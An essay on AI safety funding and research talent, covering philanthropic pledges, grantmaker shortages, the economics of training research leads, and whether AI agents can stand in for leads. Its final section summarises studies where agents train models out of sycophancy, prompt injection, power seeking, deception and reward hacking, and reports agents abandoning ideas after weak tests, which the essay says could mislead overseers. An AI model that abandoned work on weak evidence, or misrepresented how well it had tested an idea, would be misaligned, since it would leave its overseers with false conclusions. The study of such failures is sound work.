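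Some established leads have no trouble raising money. In November 2025, Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36.6 million, partly to study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm. An extra million dollars would matter little to a group with a grant that large, and Redwood already has people who can set its direction.

### Has the money from AI companies arrived?

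The next increase is supposed to come from people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's price in a recent funding round. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and at the offering price the same pledges were worth $112 billion.

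Very little of this could have reached alignment researchers by the end of November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three separate sources of money, all of which depend on Anthropic's share price:

| Source | Estimated value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company had contributed the shares but had announced no timetable for giving money away |
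| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $76 billion | Most holders could not sell for up to 180 days |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders could not sell some of their shares for up to a year |

The 180-day limit ends in mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner. After that, employees may put their shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out money. According to Transformer, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, so some may already have been giving.

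Nobody has said how much will go to alignment. If 1% of the founders' pledged $112 billion went to alignment research over ten years, that would be $112 million a year, somewhat less than Coefficient's technical team gave in 2025. Anthropic's announced commitments are for other purposes. Canelakes lists $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits.

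Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) says the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants and expected to spend over $1 billion across its programs within a year. But the $130 million covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, and Zaremba didn't say how it was divided. In October the foundation gave another $50 million to 163 community nonprofits, which work on local services, the arts and journalism, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

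In December 2026 the field has considerably more money than in 2023, but the largest sums are still promises. People who take jobs or start organizations because they expect this money could find that it never arrives, as happened when FTX collapsed. Anthropic, however, sells a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, told Transformer that donations from shares its employees had legitimately earned would not be clawed back, even if the AI industry collapsed. The shares could still lose much of their value. TNW points out that if AI companies' share prices fell, funding for outside scrutiny of those companies would also fall.

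A fall in the price of AI companies' shares could also cut funding for two redundant research paths at the same time if both rely on those shares, even if their ideas about alignment differ. Some organizations don't accept this money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it doesn't take donations from AI companies or their executives.

### Are there enough people to give the money away?

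In March 2026 a former grantmaker estimated, quickly and with little confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time, or 70 to 90 including program leaders and advisers. Funders' figures from a few months later give about 110 staff, 70 of them at Coefficient. The number may have grown, or the two counts may use different definitions of the job. If funders give away $1.3 billion in 2026, that is about $12 million per person for 110 people, or $22 million to $43 million per person for 30 to 60.

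The best evidence that a shortage of grantmakers' time limits research comes from Coefficient. Its technical safety team roughly tripled in size over a year, and its annual grants more than tripled. The team thought each dollar did about as much good as before. If good projects had been running out, a larger team should have found worse ones. A former grantmaker also regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to examine them properly.

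This evidence comes from the funder and from somebody encouraging others to become grantmakers. The value of research grants, especially in alignment, is also hard to judge within a year. The number of good applicants may have been rising too, in which case the larger team only partly explains the larger total. Still, a team with only three people investigating grants in late 2025 was probably missing some worthwhile projects.

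A shortage of grantmakers probably hurts new research paths most, because grantmakers can judge an established group by its results, but to assess a newcomer's idea they have to read it closely, question the applicant and perhaps consult experts. Good grantmakers also suggest new projects and look for people to run them. In 2019, Coefficient's predecessor gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which had five fellows and no permanent staff in its first round. This was an excellent use of a small grant, but Coefficient selected it as an example of success, so it doesn't show how often such grants fail.

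Grantmaking can also take people away from research. The former grantmaker thought the case for becoming a grantmaker was especially strong for people with technical skills who were mostly considering research jobs. If one of them would otherwise have become a research lead, the field loses a possible research path but gains someone who can help others start. Redundancy increases if that person's grants open more than one path that would not otherwise have existed. This seems quite possible for someone who directs $20 million a year, but much less so if most of the money goes to groups that other funders would have supported anyway.

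### Does it matter whose money it is?

Coefficient's grants account for about three-quarters of the 2025 total in the funding table. Its share probably fell in 2026, perhaps to half or less, but its views still strongly influence which research continues. If the same people approve both paths, they may reject any approach they consider unpromising and leave the field with two versions of the approach they like.

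By early 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of organizations associated with the rationalist community, such as MIRI, possibly for good reasons. An approach that the largest funder rejects needs another donor, even if Coefficient has plenty of money. Coefficient seems to accept this. Transformer reports that it has publicly asked for more funders who could correct its blind spots. It has also estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are often two to five times as cost-effective as its own last dollar on AI safety.

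A million dollars from a donor with different views may therefore add more redundancy than another million from Coefficient. Anthropic's staff may not be such donors. Many of them know people in the AI safety community and share its outlook, and according to Transformer, groups that oppose the industry more directly, including MIRI, are unlikely to receive much of their money. If employees let Coefficient choose the grants, there will be more money but not many more independent opinions about what to fund.

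In 2026, a writer on AI safety funding urged individual donors to give to groups that lobby for AI laws, arguing that research charities now have ample money and lobbying groups do not. This is partly because Good Ventures, as a private foundation, can't fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, so its money goes mainly to other work. But according to Canelakes, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to one advocacy group, Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

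The claim that research charities have enough money is also too broad. It fits Redwood much better than it fits an organization whose agenda the largest funder has rejected, or a new group that nobody has assessed yet. In the 2024 interviews by yams and colleagues, small research organizations still described themselves as short of money. A donor who hears this claim could easily overlook the groups most likely to provide a second, independent research path.

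### A million dollars or one more research lead?

A second path needs a lead, money, and a funder who trusts that lead. Suppose that in one year ten people are ready to lead new paths, there is enough money to start eight, and grantmakers have time to assess only four. Then only four paths can start. Another million dollars or an eleventh lead wouldn't help, because grantmakers could still assess only four. Another grantmaker who could assess two more proposals would raise the number to six. If there were only enough money for three paths, another million dollars could start a fourth, but another grantmaker wouldn't help.

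The people in this dispute were often describing different shortages, and they had people at different levels of seniority in mind. Their arguments have these implications for a second path:

| Argument | People it mainly concerns | What another $1 million would do | What another research lead would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent is short (2015 and 2018) | Researchers who can open or define a field | Little, because donors already can't find enough such people | Probably open a path, because donors are waiting |
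| Money is short (2023) | Individuals and new projects, many of them junior | Open a path if one of the rejected applicants is ready to lead it | Little, unless the lead can win money from other applicants |
| Organizations are short (2023) | People who could contribute within one to six months | Pay a small team for a year | Give some of those people a direction to work on |
| Grantmakers are short (2026) | People who assess and start projects | Little, because existing money is already waiting for decisions | Open a path quickly if funders already trust the lead |

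Several of these claims can be true at once. In 2023 a capable junior researcher could fail to get a small grant while a large funder struggled to find anyone to start a new agenda. Paying the junior researcher a salary might have been a very good use of money, but it would have added a contributor, and perhaps a lead only some years later. How quickly a contributor becomes a lead depends on training, which a one-time grant doesn't speed up by itself.

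A million dollars would pay a team of five for one year at $200,000 each, and an alignment agenda usually needs longer than that to produce a result. People with secure jobs may not leave them for one year of funding, especially after FTX's collapse. Someone whom funders already trust can probably raise the first million and the next few as well.

At the end of 2026, one more trusted research lead would therefore probably do more to open a second path than another million dollars. The difference is likely to be large for approaches the main funders already like. It may be small or even reversed for an approach they reject, if someone is ready to lead it and lacks only money. Nobody has published a count of such people. Funders could produce one by listing the proposals for new research directions they turned down and noting whether the reason was lack of money, doubts about the lead, or lack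 of time to decide.

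## How quickly can money produce more research leads?

A donor who can't find a research lead to fund could pay to train one, or offer enough to recruit one from another field. If this works reliably, more funding would fix a talent shortage, but a program would get its second research path some years later than it wanted. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long the delay is and how much time the program has.

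A higher salary offer produces a research lead quickly only if somebody suitable already exists. Eric Weinstein has argued that long-term labor shortages do not arise naturally in market economies. He blames them on employers or governments that interfere with wages, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How the U.S. New Economy Business Model has devalued science & engineering PhDs*. By this reasoning, alignment organizations that can't find leads should keep raising their offers until they can. But most of the people who would benefit from solving alignment aren't paying for the research, so salaries may never rise to match its value.

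Besides raising pay, funders can relieve existing leads of administrative work, pay for training, or start new organizations where more people get a chance to lead. These options take very different amounts of time.

### Higher pay

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from a simple identity. If N researchers earn an average wage w, then spending on them is

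E = N × w

If the number of research leads can't change, doubling the money spent on their pay just doubles what each one earns. One laboratory can still hire by outbidding another, but the total number of leads stays the same. Suppose alignment has 50 research leads who earn $300,000 each, for a total of $15 million. If funders double that budget and only five more leads appear, the number of leads rises by 10% and average pay rises to about $545,000.

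Romer used a fixed supply as a simple starting case, which he thought was reasonable because students chose scientific careers with very little information about pay. His research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programs in science and engineering for application material, and none supplied the distribution of their graduates' salaries. By comparison, seven of ten business schools included salary information.

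Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data to show that government research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. Most research spending is pay, and the supply of research workers responds little to higher wages, so a significant fraction of any increase in spending goes into higher pay rather than more research. He concluded that conventional estimates of how well research funding works may be 30% to 50% too high. Higher wages also make research more expensive for companies that receive no government money, so they do less of it.

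Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that Goolsbee used data from 1968 to 1994 and accepted that research subsidies can encourage more people to choose scientific careers. His concession is a version of the claim that more funding can relieve a talent shortage after a delay.

Goolsbee's result may be too pessimistic for alignment. The US government paid for a large fraction of the country's research, so it couldn't expand much without competing for the same people. Alignment employs a tiny share of the world's machine learning researchers and could grow a lot by attracting a few hundred of them. The supply of research contributors therefore probably responds quite strongly to pay. Leads are harder to recruit, because someone who has run a successful laboratory elsewhere still has to learn enough about alignment to choose good questions.

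*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to grants for particular topics. It took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to move to even a slightly different topic. However, these grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A large alignment program might similarly pay a lot for each recruit and get very good people. Physicists changed topics quickly during World War II, but the war gave them reasons other than pay.

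Researchers who work on making AI more capable already know how current models work, so they would have less to learn. But their employers can respond with higher offers, and some of the donor's money then goes into a bidding war.

### When established leads arrive from elsewhere

American chemistry gained a group of senior researchers after 1933, when the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome professors. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studies what happened to American patents afterward.

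Moser and colleagues identified 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. Of these, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of the 93 went on to work professionally in the United States. They compared 60 classes of patents in which at least one émigré held a patent with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

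The émigrés may have ended up in less promising fields, partly because of antisemitism. DuPont, for example, turned away the prominent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. When Moser and colleagues corrected for this by using the earlier specialties of all the dismissed chemists, the estimated increase was 71%. Their estimates shrank most when they allowed for existing trends in each patent class, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

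The growth came from new people, not from higher productivity among inventors already working in those fields. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes. This is encouraging for redundant research paths because it suggests that a few established leads can draw many others into a direction. But the growth took time. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active only after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s.

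New arrivals can also hinder researchers already in a field. Moser and colleagues cite a study by Borjas and Doran in which American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, possibly because the two groups competed for journal space and other resources. New and established alignment researchers might compete for computing power or grantmakers' attention.

The comparison with alignment is weakest in where the leads came from. The émigré chemists were 45 years old on average in 1933 and already had specialties, whereas a physicist who moves into alignment has to learn a new one. The United States got the chemists because Germany drove them out, and no salary offer can replicate that. Patents are also an imperfect measure here because they count inventions, not separately led attempts at the same result.

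### Giving existing leads more time

Hiring a manager or an assistant can free up a research lead's time within months. Suppose a lead spends 30% of the week on hiring, fundraising and administration, and a manager takes over half of that. The lead's time for research and mentoring rises from 70% to 85%, a gain of 21%. If this worked for 100 leads, the field would gain the equivalent of about 21 more leads.

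In the earlier model, reducing the leads' setup work can determine whether a second path is worthwhile. Six leads had a 35% chance of success on one path but only 24% when split across two, because setting up each path took two leads' work. If support staff reduce that to one lead's work per path, the chance becomes 39% with one path and 40% with two, so dividing the leads no longer lowers the odds.

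Even if managers took over everything except research and mentoring, the leads in this example would have only 43% more time for those two tasks, a one-time gain. Hiring managers also doesn't bring the field anyone with a different idea about how to solve the alignment problem.

### What happened when biomedical funding doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government nearly doubled the NIH's annual budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined how this affected researchers.

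In an American biomedical laboratory, a principal investigator, roughly equivalent to a research lead, usually wins the grants and runs the laboratory, while postdocs and graduate students do most of the hands-on work. During the doubling, the number of postdocs rose rapidly while the number of principal investigators barely changed. This contrast depends on which researchers are counted. Freeman and Van Reenen also report that senior life-science faculty grew by 13% and postdocs in the biological sciences by 18%, both much less than funding grew.

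The number of newcomers who won the main type of NIH research grant rose 16%, from 1,484 in 1998 to 1,720 in 2003. By 2006 it had fallen to 1,384, lower than before the NIH budget doubled. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate, with no clear jump, although Freeman and Van Reenen say they can't rule out that the money produced more and better science than there would otherwise have been.

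Five years may have been too short for the money to produce new research leads. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 article by the same two economists in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that scientists who won their first such grant in 2005 were 42.9 years old on average, up from 35.2 in 1970. Many people who became postdocs during the boom would have been ready to lead only after it ended. By then real funding was falling, and the NIH cut the number of principal investigators in its own laboratories by 9%.

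In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. No more than 20% to 30% of the additional postdocs in the 2000s could expect academic research positions. There were too few positions for them to move into, and postdocs presumably hadn't become less able by enough to explain the drop.

Alignment could repeat this if fellowships expand faster than jobs that let people set their own direction. But it has some advantages over biomedicine. A biologist who wants to lead usually needs a university post and a laboratory, while someone with an alignment idea may need only a salary, some computing power and a few colleagues. In 2003 the NIH also gave more than three times as many of its main grants to experienced applicants as to new ones, so a funder that backs new leads directly should get more of them.

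Unstable funding also takes up leads' time. As the odds of winning an NIH grant fell, researchers applied more often, and by 2007 they were submitting about two proposals for each award. Longer grants would spare alignment research leads some of the work of applying.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual growth because disruption rises faster than the size of the change. Building five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. Suppose the disruption from adding x leads in a year is proportional to x². Adding 12 leads in one year causes 144 units of disruption, while adding three a year for four years causes 36. But gradual growth adds only three of the 12 leads in the first year, so a close deadline can justify adding them all at once.

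### How much does the mentor matter?

Funders can enlarge a training program quickly if they accept less experienced mentors. Dismissals of professors in Germany give some idea of how much this harms students. The government dismissed about 18% of mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. Some departments lost more than half of their staff, while others lost nobody. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compared students whose departments lost staff with students whose departments didn't.

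Waldinger measured the quality of a department's faculty by its average citations. He estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points. He estimated that it also added 6.3 lifetime citations per student, compared with an average of about 11.

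Becoming a full professor is the closest of these outcomes to becoming a research lead, and 10 percentage points is a large difference. A program that turns 20% of its trainees into leads instead of 10% doubles its output without taking more people. Some of the benefit may have come from eminent professors' contacts rather than their teaching. Mathematicians also had well-defined problems and could check a proof. It is unclear whether mentors matter more or less in alignment, where they have less settled knowledge to pass on but students are less likely to notice their own mistakes.

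Established researchers seem to depend less on their local colleagues. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same wave of dismissals, found that the quality of professors' co-authors affected their productivity, but the quality of the local faculty did not. If three of six leads leave to start a second path, the other three may do their own research about as well as before, as long as their collaborations continue. The juniors whom all six were training might lose more.

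In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its human capital to dismissals lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower. When wartime bombing destroyed 10% of a department's physical capital, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. Moser and colleagues attribute the lasting decline after dismissals to weaker hires in later years. A field may therefore need good leads partly to recruit their successors.

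Equipment can matter more than this suggests. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* examines fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, while those who lost specialized equipment and materials built up over time had a lasting drop in output. An alignment group can rent computing power, but its own datasets and software may be harder to replace.

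Waldinger's 2016 comparison suggests that good scientists were hard to replace. But it also concerns losses, so it can't show how quickly a funder could have added 10% more of them.

### How fast can a field train its own leads?

Suppose each lead trains m people at a time for T years, and a share f of them become leads. Each lead then produces mf new leads every T years, so the number of leads grows each year by a fraction of about

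mf/T

With m = 3, T = 3 and f = 0.1, the number of leads grows 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. With f = 0.3, it doubles in under three years. These inputs are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for alignment.

The formula is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that some trainees are always about to finish and that new leads start training others immediately. If nobody is in training at the start, nobody finishes for three years. The last three columns below assume that 100 leads each take on three people and train them for three years. The original leads and the new ones then each take on three more, and the cycle repeats.

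| Share who become leads (f) | Doubling time from the formula | Leads after 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 115 | 132 | 152 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 130 | 169 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 160 | 256 | 410 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 190 | 361 | 686 |

Some leads will also retire or move to other work. If 5% leave each year, growth at f = 0.1 falls from 10% to 5% a year, and doubling takes 14 years. Longer training also slows growth. Romer puts a doctorate at four to eight years, and with T = 6 every doubling time in the table is twice as long.

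The share of trainees who become leads, f, is the most important unknown. About 10% of earlier MATS fellows founded an AI safety organization, but this is a crude proxy, and many of them had probably learned a good deal elsewhere. The NIH's experience suggests that f also depends on how many positions are open to new leads, which money can change fairly directly. Taking more trainees may not help. If each lead takes six trainees instead of three and f falls by half, the field gets the same number of new leads and more than twice as many trainees who don't become leads.

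Training also takes up mentors' research time. Suppose each trainee needs 10% of a lead's time. At f = 0.1, it takes ten trainees to produce one lead, so each new lead uses three years of existing leads' time. At f = 0.3, each new lead uses one year.

If all 100 leads train three people each, they do the work of 70 for the first three years. If the new leads also train others, total research catches up with what the original 100 would have done without training anyone after about ten years at f = 0.1, and just under six at f = 0.3. These figures ignore the useful work that trainees do during training, which may be considerable, and the value of those who become research contributors rather than leads.

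For a program with six leads, f = 0.1 gives about two new leads after three years and four after six. In the earlier example with set-up losses, two extra leads were too few to start a second path, while four raised the chance of success from 35% to 50%. The program would therefore wait about six years for a useful second path, or three years at f = 0.3. The new leads would have learned from the people running the first path, so they might well share the same mistaken assumptions.

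### New organizations

A new organization can raise f by hiring people who are nearly ready to lead research and requiring them to choose a direction. If people can learn leadership on the job, a claim made in the 2023 argument for more organizations, this could take one or two years and little of existing leads' time.

If a funder gives ten untested leaders $1 million each, enough for a small team for a year, and three of them turn out to be good, each new lead costs about $3.3 million. Training people under established leads at $150,000 a year for three years would cost $4.5 million per new lead at f = 0.1, or $1.5 million at f = 0.3. On these invented figures neither route is clearly cheaper, but new organizations save mentors' time and may also produce more independent paths, since their leaders haven't spent years working under the same mentors.

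The funder still has to decide which three of the ten teams should get more money, and one year may not be enough to tell. The other seven teams' work is not necessarily wasted, since their members may be more useful elsewhere afterward. But recruiting for ten teams could draw contributors away from existing paths, and each team takes work to set up.

### How much money could the field use?

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models how much money could reach AI safety over the next decade. The model is a scenario rather than a forecast, and he invites people to challenge its assumptions. In the model, the money comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and money from both becomes much easier to spend in 2028.

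| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Funding in 2025 | $0.22 billion |
| Funding available in 2027 | $0.41 billion |
| Funding available in 2028 | $6.84 billion (31 times the 2025 level) |
| Amount the field could responsibly use in 2028 | $0.92 billion (4.2 times the 2025 level) |
| Unused money from 2028 to 2032 | About $20 billion |
| Amount the field could use in 2035 | $14.86 billion |

In Chuzeville's scenario, available funding stays roughly flat after 2028, but the field can't use all of it until 2033. The talent limit in this scenario is therefore a delay of about five years.

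That result depends on the amount the field can use growing very fast, from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035. This is a 16-fold increase in seven years, or about 49% a year. Growth has to be even faster in the early years. If $20 billion of the roughly $34 billion available from 2028 to 2032 goes unused, the field uses about $14 billion, but steady 49% growth would let it use only about $12 billion.

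The number of research leads would probably grow more slowly than funding. Under the training formula, it doubles in seven years at f = 0.1, so each lead would have to make good use of eight times as much money. At f = 0.3, the number of leads grows about eightfold, and each would have to use twice as much. If people start three years of training when the money arrives in 2028, the first will finish in 2031. Until then, growth would have to come from people already in training, senior people from other fields, or larger budgets for each lead.

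Larger budgets are quite possible, because experiments on advanced AI systems can use a lot of computing power. But a field can spend far more without opening any new research paths. Doubling everyone's salary, for example, doubles the money the field can absorb, as Romer's identity shows. The most money a field can absorb is therefore a poor measure of how many paths it can run.

The 2028 figure could also be too low. The broader estimates for 2025 add up to about $540 million, well over twice Chuzeville's baseline, and even the cautious total for 2026 is above $0.92 billion. Most of the difference is probably because he counts only what he calls strict AI safety, and a field can also spend more money than it can use well. Still, the field may already have passed his limit under a broader definition, so the limit shouldn't carry much weight.

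Chuzeville suggests funders could hold unused money, release it in stages, or spend it on increasing the field's capacity. Using some of it for training before 2028 would help more than waiting, if they can borrow against it or find other donors.

### Training time and AI timelines

Published forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly all intellectual work range from a few years to several decades. If alignment has to be solved before then, the forecast largely determines whether training new leads is worthwhile. The next table uses the same assumptions as before and counts the years of research that a field of 100 leads completes before a deadline. With five years, the leads train one cohort, and with ten, they train two. After that, they spend all their time on research.

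| Deadline | No training | Training, f = 0.1 | Training, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 500 | 470 | 590 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 1,159 | 2,053 |

If the deadline is two years away, nobody finishes training in time, and mentoring reduces research by 30%. Money can then buy more time for existing leads and perhaps attract people who can already lead, but a field without enough leads is still limited by talent, however much money it has. If the deadline is decades away, more funding can eventually remove a talent limit, provided that funders keep paying long enough for trainees to find positions.

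In between, the result depends heavily on f. At f = 0.1, training one cohort reduces the field's total research by 6% if the field has five years and increases it by 12% if it has ten. That is a fairly small risk when the deadline is unknown, and it leaves 30 more people who could lead a second path.

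## Can AI systems replace scarce research leads?

Training a research lead takes years, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow. If AI could do a lead's job, a field short of leads could start a second research path as soon as someone paid for the computing power. AI agents can work on a task for hours or days with little supervision, and they already do much of what research contributors do, such as writing code and running experiments. It is much less clear that they can choose a problem, judge whether the evidence is good enough, and decide when to give up, as a lead must.

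### Problems that come with a score

Agents do best at alignment research when a computer can score each attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave ten problems of this kind to agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each problem was a type of bad behavior to train out of a small language model:

| Failure | What the model does |
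|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
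| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. On each benchmark, a method's score was

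(result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models and in simulated conversations, and the improvements mostly persisted.

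Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If each attempt had a 2% chance of beating the best human idea, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 150 independent attempts did.

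On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%, according to Anthropic's own summary of the study. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The 28 researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Cheap trial and error is still very useful. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, excluding the computing power for training. A researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200.

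Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two sets reached similar scores. In both sets, however, people had already defined the problem by choosing the failures, building the tests and deciding which shortcuts to forbid, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without a research lead. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, describes benchmark design as often the hardest part of empirical alignment work and groups it with conceptual research. Some dangerous failures may have no benchmark yet, which would leave agents like these without a score to improve.

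Agents have also become good at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight machine learning tasks, in which the models proposed experiments and a separate agent ran them. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each task served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the cost.

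This comes closer to a lead's work, because deciding what to try next takes judgment, but each task had a clear goal and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks the result wasn't statistically significant. They didn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. They also found no wholly new component in any submission, whether by a model or a human expert.

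### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something more like leading a project. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent running Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to review the result as they would a conference submission. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and further credits for experiments.

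The agents handled all of the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and settled for narrower claims. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

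Agents that behave like this would be poor leads for a redundant path. If an agent abandons a good idea after a weak test, the program's overseers may wrongly conclude that the idea can't work. They would then have learned little from funding the second path.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and some of the core team were already skeptical that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. The team disclosed both problems and repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. A bigger reason for caution is that models have improved since. On Jaffe and Sherburn's scale, Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, slightly below the expert standard, while Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Kirgis experiment with the newer models.

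### Choosing between proposals

A lead who can start only one project has to pick it before knowing how it will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of choice by showing them 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which was better. The right answer was whichever proposal experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss. Most models did little better than chance, including some among the best at other kinds of work.

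The gap may be smaller than it seems, because the margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, a task closer to choosing a research direction than comparing two answers to the same question is. The researchers' judgment wasn't especially reliable, since they agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% partly by keeping only pairs where the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' favorites may not have been the best ones.

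In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five, and ranked each set. Kanke then had the experiments carried out. AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of its five more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had proposed first.

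In a larger experiment that ended in November, nearly 1,000 AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal, according to the Russian-language news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). AI judges rated a sample of the studies above comparable human papers for rigor and slightly below them for novelty and importance. People set the general directions and budgets, and within those the agents often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests.

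People also had to work out which results deserved attention. Spending an hour on each of the 936 studies would take one person 23 weeks of full-time work. Agents that produce research faster than people can judge it may therefore make leads' time even scarcer.

### What people still do

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in the research organization worked. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

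High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. That isn't strong evidence by itself, since an important decision can take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI is describing its own product, but it has no obvious interest in admitting that people are still needed. In an external assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies, which Kanke cites, METR similarly found no sign that the companies were leaving research agendas or budgets to agents.

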